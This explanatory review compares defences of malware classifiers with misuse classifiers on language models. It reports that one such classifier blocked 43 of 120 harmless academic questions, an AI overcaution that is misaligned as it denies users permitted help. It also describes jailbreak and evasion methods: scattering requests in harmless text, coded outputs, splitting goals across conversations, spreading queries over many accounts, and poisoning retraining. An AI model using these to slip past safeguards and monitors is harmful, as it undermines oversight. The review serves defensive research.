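A newer competition tested defenses for Android. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network, organized it for the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). It had separate tracks for attacks on Drebin feature vectors, attacks on real apps, and changes in malware over time.

Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues explain on the competition's website that entrants ran the organizers' code on their own detectors and submitted the results, so no outsider attacked the entries. This made the tests repeatable and gave every entrant the same attack, but nobody adapted the attack to unusual defenses.

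The winner of the first track was a system that Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe in *DeepTrust*. It uses two neural networks, one with strong adversarial training and one with weaker training and fewer false positives:

1. If the strong network's score is at least 0.78, the app is malicious.
2. Otherwise, if the weaker network's score is at least 0.5, the app is malicious.
3. If neither applies, a model trained on benign apps decides whether to accept the weaker network's benign verdict. If it doesn't, the strong network decides, now with a threshold of 0.5.

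Detectors in the competition were trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. Entries in the first two tracks could flag at most 1% of the benign apps. The table shows detection rates in the first track, where the attack had access to each detector's scores and could change up to 100 features. SVM-CB limits the weights of features that are unstable over time, and C-PCT is a neural network designed for repeated updates.

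| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM (baseline) | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Drebin (baseline) | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Under the strongest attack, DeepTrust detected 19.9% of the malware and the next-best detector 5.4%, which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe as a 266% improvement. Four-fifths of the malware still evaded DeepTrust. It also flagged 49 benign apps, more than twice as many as Sec-SVM and one below the limit of 50.

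Part of its advantage may come from giving attackers misleading feedback. The score an attacker sees can come from either network, so a change that lowers one network's score may seem to have no effect. But any app that both networks score below 0.5 passes, whatever the third step decides. An attack that lowered both scores together might do better, but the competition didn't include one.

In the second track, attackers altered real apps without knowledge of the detector. C-PCT was the best official entry, detecting 35.8% of the altered malware, compared with 11.7% for Sec-SVM. DeepTrust was not an official entry in this track, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that it detected 77.7%, almost the same as without an attack. Given DeepTrust's result in the first track, this high detection rate probably reflects the limits of an attacker who knows nothing about the detector more than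 it reflects DeepTrust's robustness.

In the third track, which included no attacks, ordinary Drebin came first with an F1 of 0.793 over the test period. DeepTrust was second with 0.782, so its added robustness reduced accuracy on newer apps only slightly.

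## What antivirus, endpoint and email vendors deployed

The competition allowed defenses to wrongly flag up to 1% of benign files. Commercial classifiers often have to meet much stricter limits. Vendors also publish less about these classifiers than researchers do about prototypes.

Microsoft and Google have described defenses in working products and published figures for them. BlackBerry Cylance and CrowdStrike, which sell endpoint protection (security software for a company's computers), say they have hardened their classifiers but give little evidence of how well the hardened products perform. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, has published experiments on a model similar to its own, but these don't show that it deployed a defense. Nearly all the figures come from the vendors' own staff, who usually don't give a false-positive rate.

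### Microsoft's monotonic models

In late 2018, Microsoft added monotonic models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus, citing the work of Incer and colleagues as its inspiration. The first were logistic regressions whose scores can't fall when an attacker adds content. By 2019, Microsoft had three such models for different attack scenarios. It reported that one of them was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

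Microsoft's *Inside out*, from the same year, says that Defender's antivirus caught five billion threats on devices every month. If each of the 200,000 devices had one threat, those threats would make up 0.004% of that total. But the other models had missed them, so catching them mattered more than catching the same number of typical threats. Microsoft doesn't give the model's false-positive rate or say how often a later layer would have stopped the same malware.

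The monotonic models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs both kinds in a stacked ensemble, where another model takes the classifiers' outputs and produces the verdict. The proof for monotonic models doesn't automatically cover that verdict. Added content can still lower an ordinary classifier's score, and the combined score may fall with it, unless a high score from a monotonic model is enough to block the file. The 200,000 devices suggest that a high monotonic score is sometimes enough.

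### Signed ransomware

Software companies sign their programs with certificates that identify the publisher. A trusted signature is usually good evidence that a program is benign, so an ordinary classifier may let it heavily lower the program's malware score. Some malware authors have exploited this by impersonating registered businesses to get real certificates. Microsoft's main example is LockerGoga, ransomware that appeared in early 2019 and hit industrial companies.

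Suppose, as an invented example, that a certificate has a weight of −2.0 in an ordinary model and zero in a monotonic one. Adding a certificate to malware lowers its score in the ordinary model but not in the monotonic one. The drawback is that a certificate also can't lower the score of a legitimate encryption tool, so the monotonic model needs a higher threshold to avoid flagging the tool.

| File | Ordinary model, threshold 1.0 | Monotonic model, threshold 2.0 |
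|---|---|---|
| Signed ransomware | 0.5 (missed) | 2.5 (flagged) |
| Signed encryption tool | −0.2 (cleared) | 1.8 (cleared) |
| Unsigned malware | 1.5 (flagged) | 1.5 (missed) |

Each model misses one malicious file that the other catches, so it makes sense to run both.

Incer and colleagues limited their signature features to particular trusted companies. Treating any trusted certificate as evidence that a file is safe is riskier, because an attacker needs to deceive only one certificate issuer. Microsoft doesn't report how many LockerGoga files its monotonic models blocked.

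### Hosting the model in the cloud

Malware authors have traditionally tested new versions against antivirus products on their own computers, changing them until no product detected them. Many of Microsoft's models run only on its servers. When Defender encounters an unknown file, it sends the servers a description of the file's features and receives a verdict. Attackers therefore have to either release their malware without testing it against those models or test it where Microsoft can watch.

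This protection is incomplete because Defender also has lighter models on the device, which attackers can test offline. Attackers can also use the cloud service's results to train a substitute model. Kaspersky simulated this with a malware classifier similar to the one in its product. The simulated attacker knew how the product extracted features and could scan files with it, but couldn't see the model. Attacks developed on substitutes worked about as well as attacks developed with full access to the model, though they needed more steps. The attacker first had to label a large collection of files, which a vendor might notice.

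Attackers can also send the vendor misleading data. *Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, 2018) describes a case at Microsoft in which attackers guessed a model's main features, including the digital certificate, and generated fake traffic. The team added models that used other features to keep this traffic out of the training data.

Microsoft's monotonic models seem to have stayed in use. Later Microsoft documentation still lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among Defender's cloud engines. The page is undated but cites a 2023 product test. However, the relevant sentences are identical to those in the 2019 article, so Microsoft may not have reviewed them since.

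### Gmail's file-type model

Gmail first runs a fast signature check on attachments, then uses file-type detectors to send each file to a suitable scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of these detectors is Magika, a neural network that reads the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file and classifies it as one of 113 types. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

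Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), working at Google and Google DeepMind, tested this weakness in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Gmail used the same Magika weights that Google had published, so any attacker could have had white-box access. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of test files when the researchers ignored whether the files still worked. When they changed only the parts of a file that its format leaves free, 13 bytes were enough to reach 90% across seven common formats.

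These percentages measure file-type errors, not malware delivered to users. The researchers got a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, but they chose a file that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect. They also had to get around Gmail's separate checks on file extensions, and the workaround could make a recipient less likely to open the file.

Google's first option was to keep a different version of the model private. The researchers tested several ways of doing this against attackers who trained substitute models on similar data.

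| Private version | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrained from a different random start | 35% success with 10 changed bytes and one substitute, much higher with many substitutes |
| Reads bytes from secret positions | Over 90% success with enough substitutes |
| Adversarially trained | Nearly 100% success once the attacker changed more bytes than in training |
| Scrambles its input with a secret key | 20% success with 50 changed bytes and 512 substitutes |

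The last version went into production. It splits the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads into 96 blocks and scrambles each with a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. Changing one byte can then affect several of the values the network receives, in a way that is hard to predict without the key. Identical blocks still produce identical results, which probably helps the network learn to recognize file types. More rounds significantly reduced the network's accuracy. One round takes less than a microsecond per file.

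The drop in attack success from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes exaggerates what the scrambling achieved, because only the first attacker had the model's weights. But secrecy alone can't explain the improvement, since attackers with enough substitute models overcame the other private versions.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the new model, or enough queries to it, could still fool it. Even random changes sometimes work if there are many of them. The researchers suspect that the method preserves accuracy because file types differ so much. Telling malware from benign programs depends on subtler differences, so the same scrambling might reduce accuracy more there.

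### Cylance's response to the 2019 bypass

In July 2019, the security company Skylight Cyber showed that appending certain strings to malware could get it past CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product based on machine learning. According to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the method succeeded about 85% of the time in Skylight's tests and 50% in Cylance's own. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

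The flaw involved a part of the model that worked as an allow-list, which vendors use to recognize acceptable programs and prevent false alarms. This one relied on details that malware could copy. A list of whole-file fingerprints, like the one in OBELISK, doesn't have this weakness because adding strings to malware won't make it match a legitimate file. According to Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Skylight considered the fatal flaw to be the lack of signatures or other rules to double-check the model's conclusion, not the list itself.

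BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal, but made three changes:

- It added controls to the parser, the software that extracts features, to detect manipulation and keep it from affecting the score.
- It strengthened the model to notice when certain features had disproportionate weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

Cylance's changes correspond to manipulation detection, limits on the influence of individual features, and feature selection. Cylance doesn't mention a change to the allow-list. It had the fix available three days after the disclosure and deployed it automatically.

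The company then asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to check the new version. The testers altered common malware using Skylight's technique and others that attackers might try. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product's machine-learning features stopped every variation. That is better evidence than the vendor's word alone, but the announcement omits the number of samples and the false-positive rate.

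CERT/CC expected the fix to stop the published strings from working and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this on experience with neural networks in other fields and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence about file structure. Experiments on Ember models and tests by Kaspersky have since shown that appended content is also a problem for other malware classifiers.

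Later that year, the slides for *Adversarial ML* (Slawinski and Fu, 2019) listed four defenses in CylancePROTECT: less reliance on features that only happen to accompany malware, adversarial training, detection of unusual files, and altered samples in the training data. The slides give no results for them. Microsoft claimed that its monotonic models were key to preventing attacks like Skylight's. The claim follows from the design if the features meet the proof's conditions, but Microsoft didn't publish a test.

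### Retraining on altered malware

CrowdStrike gives the most detailed of these accounts of adversarial retraining in a product. Its *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes an automated system that can produce millions of altered malware samples, for example by adding a megabyte of random English words or pieces of clean code. CrowdStrike says it trains its models on these samples. Because the samples are programs that can run, the company can also test them against the software on its customers' computers.

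In a CrowdStrike experiment on data chosen to resemble real files, adding more altered samples in several steps raised detection from 80% to 90% at a fixed false-positive rate, halving the share of missed malware. CrowdStrike doesn't state the false-positive rate or say whether the improved model went into the product. It also reports a 19% increase in malware samples "retained" at high confidence, but doesn't define this measure.

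Earlier research at the company tried a different kind of training. In CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), each file *x* has a twin x′ with random text appended. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

λ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Here h is the network's internal representation of a file, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which teaches the network to treat the two files alike. Values of λ around 0.01 or 0.001 worked well, while larger ones made the network less accurate. The penalized networks detected more files with random text added, but the tests didn't include text chosen to fool the networks. The experiments used Ember's data and features, and CrowdStrike warns that the results have no bearing on its products.

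Trend Micro's *Adversarial Sample Generation* recommends retraining on handcrafted variants of malware. The principle is the same as CrowdStrike's, but the paper describes research on generating samples and does not report a measured improvement in a product.

### Kaspersky's failed defenses

Kaspersky trained a neural network on about 300 million files and set a realistic threshold that allowed it to flag only one benign file in 100,000. At that setting, the network detected about 60% of malware. A simulated attacker with full access to the network then evaded it with about 89% of the malicious files. The attack edited feature vectors instead of actual files, within limits meant to represent adding sections and strings, so Kaspersky didn't test whether the altered programs worked.

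Distillation failed as a defense, and so did adding random sections and strings during training. Distillation trains a second network on the scores of the first to make its gradients less useful to an attacker.

A third method calculated each file's score several times while randomly switching off parts of the network. Scores for altered malware varied more, so Kaspersky could identify 50% of it while mislabeling about 10% of unaltered malware as altered. That error would do little harm if the product blocked both kinds of malware. But Kaspersky gives no figure for benign files, and an error rate near 10% on those would be far too high.

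Kaspersky says monotonic networks would make its attack impracticable. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), an earlier paper by its researchers, uses them to classify a log of what a program does. Because the score never falls as the log grows, a product that monitors programs as they run can act as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Kaspersky does not say in either account that it deployed the method.

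### Why stronger defenses are rare in public accounts

Monotonic models are the only certified design these vendors describe using in a product, and they need no extra calculations when classifying a file. None of the vendors describes a product that uses certified training or votes over parts of a file. Adversarial training is more common, but vendors mostly add altered samples to the training data and don't report results against an attacker who adapts to the new model.

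False positives are a major reason for caution. In the hypothetical service with 999,000 benign files a day, Kaspersky's limit allows about ten false alarms. The PDF network that Chen and colleagues trained on bounds would produce about 5,600, given its false-positive rate of 0.56%. Google rejected adversarial training for Magika for a similar reason. Training against changes to 10 bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Nasr and colleagues note that even a small drop affects millions of users, and that an attacker can respond by changing more bytes.

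Run time rules out other designs, such as random deletion, which has to classify many copies of each file. Adversarial training doesn't slow down the finished model, but the large networks that vendors may want to train this way can be slow anyway. *Collaborative Research by Microsoft and NVIDIA on Real-Time Immunity* (Starosta, Allen and Varma, 2025) describes an adversarially trained classifier for malicious network requests that took 1,240 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor. On an optimized graphics processor, it took 7.67 milliseconds and could handle more than 130 requests a second. It detected over 95% of attacks on adversarial benchmarks, at an unstated false-positive rate. Microsoft had yet to deploy it when the paper was published.

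Vendors also have to retrain quickly. A Kaspersky white paper lists fast adaptation to malware writers as a requirement, along with very low false-positive rates and interpretable models. Cylance's three-day fix would have been difficult with some of the certified models, which took days to train on only 25 features. Retraining can also make a model flag legitimate files that the previous version cleared. CrowdStrike's *AI & Machine Learning* page describes a custom training method to reduce such errors in boosted trees.

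Frequent retraining also exposes a model to poisoning. A neural network in Kaspersky's anti-spam system holds suspicious messages until the company can update its filters and scan them again. Kaspersky's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes a simulated attacker who sends spam that resembles another company's mail, so that the retrained model holds that company's real messages. The fake messages had to make up about 5% of the training data, or only 0.1% when they carried a particular date stamp. The usual accuracy measures barely changed. Comparing the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail revealed most of the attacks, but not one set to take effect a year later.

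Other layers reduce the need for any one model to be robust. In 2019, Microsoft listed seven engines in the cloud and seven on the device. Kaspersky can accept a classifier that finds only 60% of malware because its other methods can catch much of the rest. Kaspersky says one of these methods monitors a running program until it has enough evidence, then reverses the program's actions. CrowdStrike also relies on behavioral models. CERT/CC advised vendors and customers to add other kinds of detection. Real attackers may have easier options than an optimized attack on a classifier, as Nasr and colleagues point out, so a vendor can reasonably spend its effort elsewhere.

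Vendors may also use defenses that they don't disclose. Kaspersky advises extreme care in revealing how a company trains and designs its models, and Gmail's defense depends on a secret key. Public sources therefore can't show how common certified models or heavy adversarial training are in commercial products.

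## Applying these lessons to misuse classifiers on language models

Companies that run large language models have a problem much like that of antivirus vendors. A few dangerous requests arrive among a huge number of ordinary ones, and the people sending the dangerous ones reword them until one gets through. Developers train the models to refuse such requests, but jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, often defeat that training. A misuse classifier screens a model's inputs or outputs for content that the developer judges dangerous, such as instructions for making chemical weapons.

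A classifier on the prompt can block a request before the model answers, and one on the output can stop an answer partway through. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Running a probe adds almost no computation because the model produces those numbers anyway.

Researchers in this field mostly compare their work with research on image classifiers, not malware detectors, so the parallels with malware detection are mainly inferences from the two sets of results.

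### Training from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. It starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone purify restricted chemicals. The developers then train the classifiers in four steps:

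1. A language model with no safety training writes requests and answers that cover both lists.
2. Automated tools translate, paraphrase and disguise these texts while trying to preserve their meaning.
3. A language model writes new attacks from descriptions of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers add harmless texts collected from contractors, then train language models to tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

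This is a form of adversarial training in which the rules determine the labels. One resulting classifier checks prompts and another checks outputs. The output classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of one) and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

### Two systems with different strengths

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bounty program. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public product.

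The developers then trained a more practical version for chemical weapons. The guarded model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

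The bounty participants had not attacked this version, so the strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate came from different systems. The 2021 malware competition had a similar problem, because the winning defense flagged most of the benign software that its own team had collected.

### The 2026 version

Further testing showed that attackers could scatter a request across harmless text, or have the model answer in coded terms that the output classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, so they put a model that needed less computation in front of it. In the final version, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a language-model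 classifier, and the verdict combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

The table compares the designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
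| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in compute is the clearest improvement, because the robustness figures are based on very few jailbreaks. At the third design's rate, a test of 198,000 queries would find at most one jailbreak about half the time, so the final version's lower rate could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. That is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps, although the questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

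Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own figure for the older design is 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the final version.

### Refusals on ordinary traffic

As with malware, dangerous requests are so rare that most refusals will be mistakes unless the false-positive rate is very low. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% is a twentieth of the 1% allowed in the malware competitions, but 50 times Kaspersky's limit of one benign file in 100,000. Developers of language models can probably tolerate more false positives than antivirus vendors, since a user can rephrase a refused question, while a wrongly blocked program may stop a company's work.

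Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive for users. According to Grid the Grey's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, the 2026 model Claude Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Fewer than 5% of requests go to the weaker model, and a bounty program of over 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. This resembles a malware detector that abstains and sends a file to review, except that the user immediately gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

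An average error rate over all traffic can hide high error rates for particular users. An outside tester, seconds0, sent 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked every high-school biology question but none in mathematics or philosophy. This was one small test, and Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, but a developer should still measure false positives separately for biologists, chemists and security professionals, just as an antivirus vendor should test on unusual but legitimate software.

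At Google, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When choosing thresholds, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. They gave less weight to false alarms on legitimate security questions, which are much harder to distinguish from attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

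Testing a misuse classifier against a fixed list of jailbreaks has the same weakness as testing a malware detector against old attacks. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests to look like a natural part of a longer prompt. Their preferred probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests and 9% of the plain ones. They write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, though Google has deployed probes based on this research in Gemini.

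People who attack systems for money or as a profession test them harder, but they can also miss weaknesses. No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak of the table's third design that elicited answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, found that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in a later generation of models, up from minutes in an earlier one. This was about a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. These findings date from December 2025, after two years of tests, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report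 factsheet* (2025).

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, attributes the gain to companies' investment in defenses such as separate classifiers, not to more capable models. It adds that robustness varies widely between subjects and companies. A classifier trained on weapons questions does not protect against other kinds of misuse.

Hours of human work are also an unstable measure of an attack budget, because automation can suddenly reduce them. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

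### Cheap checks before costly ones

Layering is the lesson from malware detection that applies most directly. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that a lightweight first stage can tolerate more false alarms because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal. Kramár and colleagues rely on their probe when its score is very high or very low and send the remaining prompts to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 8% of prompts going to the larger model, the combined system had a lower measured error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty was wide.

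These systems share a weakness with the versions of OBELISK in which the static model could clear files. If an attacker keeps the probe's score low enough, the stronger classifier never examines the text. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their two-classifier design to flag the vast majority of their past red-team attempts. This protects against known attacks more than new ones.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Averaging a probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers, probably because their scores were less correlated.

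### Watching accounts over many queries

As with Microsoft's cloud models, every request to a hosted language model passes through the developer's servers, so attackers can't test their attacks in private. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this advantage, since users can run the model without any classifier.

In the 2026 red-team tests, participants sent about 53,000 queries per high-risk jailbreak against the oldest design and 198,000 against the newest. An attacker who sent even a small fraction of those queries from one account, and received many refusals, would stand out from ordinary users.

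But these totals pool the work of many people, and a skilled attacker may need far fewer attempts. The one jailbreak of the newest design took about 30 hours to find. An attacker could also spread queries over 1,000 accounts, leaving about 200 on each, or practice on another company's model first. Biology students and security researchers will trigger repeated alarms for legitimate reasons, so account monitoring needs its own false-positive test. Kramár and colleagues mention user-level measures as a supplement to probes. These require keeping records of private conversations, which can be more sensitive than the file features that stateful malware defenses store.

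### Retraining on a few examples

If attackers will eventually find a way through, quick repair matters. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a prompt classifier can learn from the first successful uses of a new jailbreak. They assumed that a slower check would discover the harmful answers after the model had already sent them. Their best method works as follows:

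1. Take one successful example of each jailbreak strategy.
2. Ask a language model to write up to 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful goals.
3. Retrain the classifier on these attacks and on harmless requests.
4. Reset the threshold so that the classifier refuses as many harmless requests as before.

Across six strategies and three guarded models, retraining the classifier from one example of each strategy reduced the success of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. It reduced the success of variants the classifier had not seen, such as a different way of encoding a request, by 93.6%. Without the generated examples, attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over both kinds of test, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

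The retrained classifier generalized much better than the Android detectors in *REPLICANT* did when attackers gained new code fragments. But Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance, and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the classifier after retraining. Lowd and Meek's early spam experiment had the same limitation.

Rapid response also depends on noticing the attack soon enough. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm, and that it works better when an attacker needs long access to a jailbroken model. Retraining on user traffic could also allow poisoning like that in Kaspersky's anti-spam experiment. An attacker might submit jailbreaks that resemble a legitimate group's questions so that the updated classifier refuses that group.

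When a new kind of danger changes what counts as harmful, Sharma and colleagues can respond by changing the constitution and generating new training data. They recommend complementing their classifiers with rapid response, which suits new ways of asking for something already forbidden.

### Monotonic scores and conserved features in text

Adding harmless text to a dangerous prompt resembles padding malware with benign content. If a probe scores one dangerous passage at 0.9 and nine harmless passages at 0.1 each, the average is only 0.18, but the maximum is still 0.9. Kramár and colleagues measured this effect on very long prompts made up mostly of code.

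| How the probe combines scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest token score, in the version with most false alarms | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens, weighted by relevance | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Like monotonic malware detectors, the maximum is more likely to flag a long harmless text, because the text has more chances to contain something suspicious. Averaging over short windows keeps one odd token from triggering an alarm and gave a far better balance here.

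A running maximum of a classifier's scores is monotonic in a limited sense. A classifier that processes text in order can't change its earlier scores, so adding text at the end can't lower the maximum. Sharma and colleagues train their output classifier partly on such a maximum because the system can't undo a decision to stop an answer. The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, or text placed before the dangerous passage, which can change how the classifier scores that passage. In MalSets, by contrast, each string's value is independent of the others, so additions anywhere don't weaken the defense.

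A conserved feature, one that an attack can't work without, is harder to find in language model misuse. A dangerous request doesn't depend on any particular word or phrase the way a malicious PDF may depend on a script. The closest counterpart is the dangerous information in the answer, since the attacker gains nothing unless the model reveals it in some usable form. This is a reason to check outputs as well as prompts, even though an attacker can ask the model to disguise the information.

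Disguise does reduce the model's ability. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Making this loss larger is similar to choosing malware features that are hard for attackers to change. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could preserve more of the model's ability.

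### Rewording, splitting and the missing sandbox

An attacker can change every word of a request and keep its meaning, which isn't possible with a program. No sandbox can confirm that the meaning is unchanged, so researchers use another language model to judge whether the model's answer is harmful, or they compare the answer with a list of expected details.

These checks can mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that successful bounty participants mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they looked harmless, and others got very long answers that scored well because of their length. On a sample of the participants' prompts, even a model with no safety training gave a harmful enough answer only about 16% of the time. Many prompts had probably lost their original meaning, like altered malware that no longer runs.

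Small grading decisions can also affect measured results more than the choice between two defenses. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found that changing the rules for borderline answers moved the share of answers counted as non-refusals by 16.3 percentage points, and changing the set of test questions moved it by 15.3. A report on a misuse classifier should therefore state its grading rules as carefully as its false-positive rate.

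Attackers can also split a dangerous goal into harmless-looking questions. A malware scanner can usually examine the whole program, but the parts of a dangerous project may be spread across different conversations, or even different companies. Even within one conversation, Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that became malicious over several turns, about three times its miss rate for short single requests. Linking conversations by account could help, but each additional link also increases the chance of mistaking a legitimate project for a dangerous one.

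### Whether anyone can measure progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than for earlier classifiers. In older research on images, an attack succeeded if a small change to an image produced the wrong label. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and attackers can enter any text, so researchers have no natural limit to set on how much an attacker may change an input and can't prove a useful guarantee of robustness. Automated searches for attacks work poorly on text, and human experts still found the strongest attacks when the paper appeared. Companies also change their systems without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

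They add that a language model used as a judge can favor a similar model used as a defense. If both miss the same harmful answers, the defense will seem nearly perfect. Malware researchers who take their labels from antivirus products risk a milder form of this error, but they can check a label by running the file.

Rando and colleagues also present the case against their view. Researchers may have moved from artificial problems to real ones, and preventing a few kinds of output may be easier than classifying every image correctly. Layers of imperfect safeguards might also reduce harm enough in practice. They reply that a harmful answer can take too many forms to rule out, and that secrecy about safeguards prevents outsiders from testing them properly.

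The British results fit both sides of this argument, since jailbreaks took much longer to find but testers still found them in every system. Rando and colleagues accept that average robustness may be improving but deny that the worst case has improved much. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems that researchers can define exactly. Anthropic's tests partly do this by fixing the questions and the level of detail that counts as success, but they cover only a few weapons-related questions.
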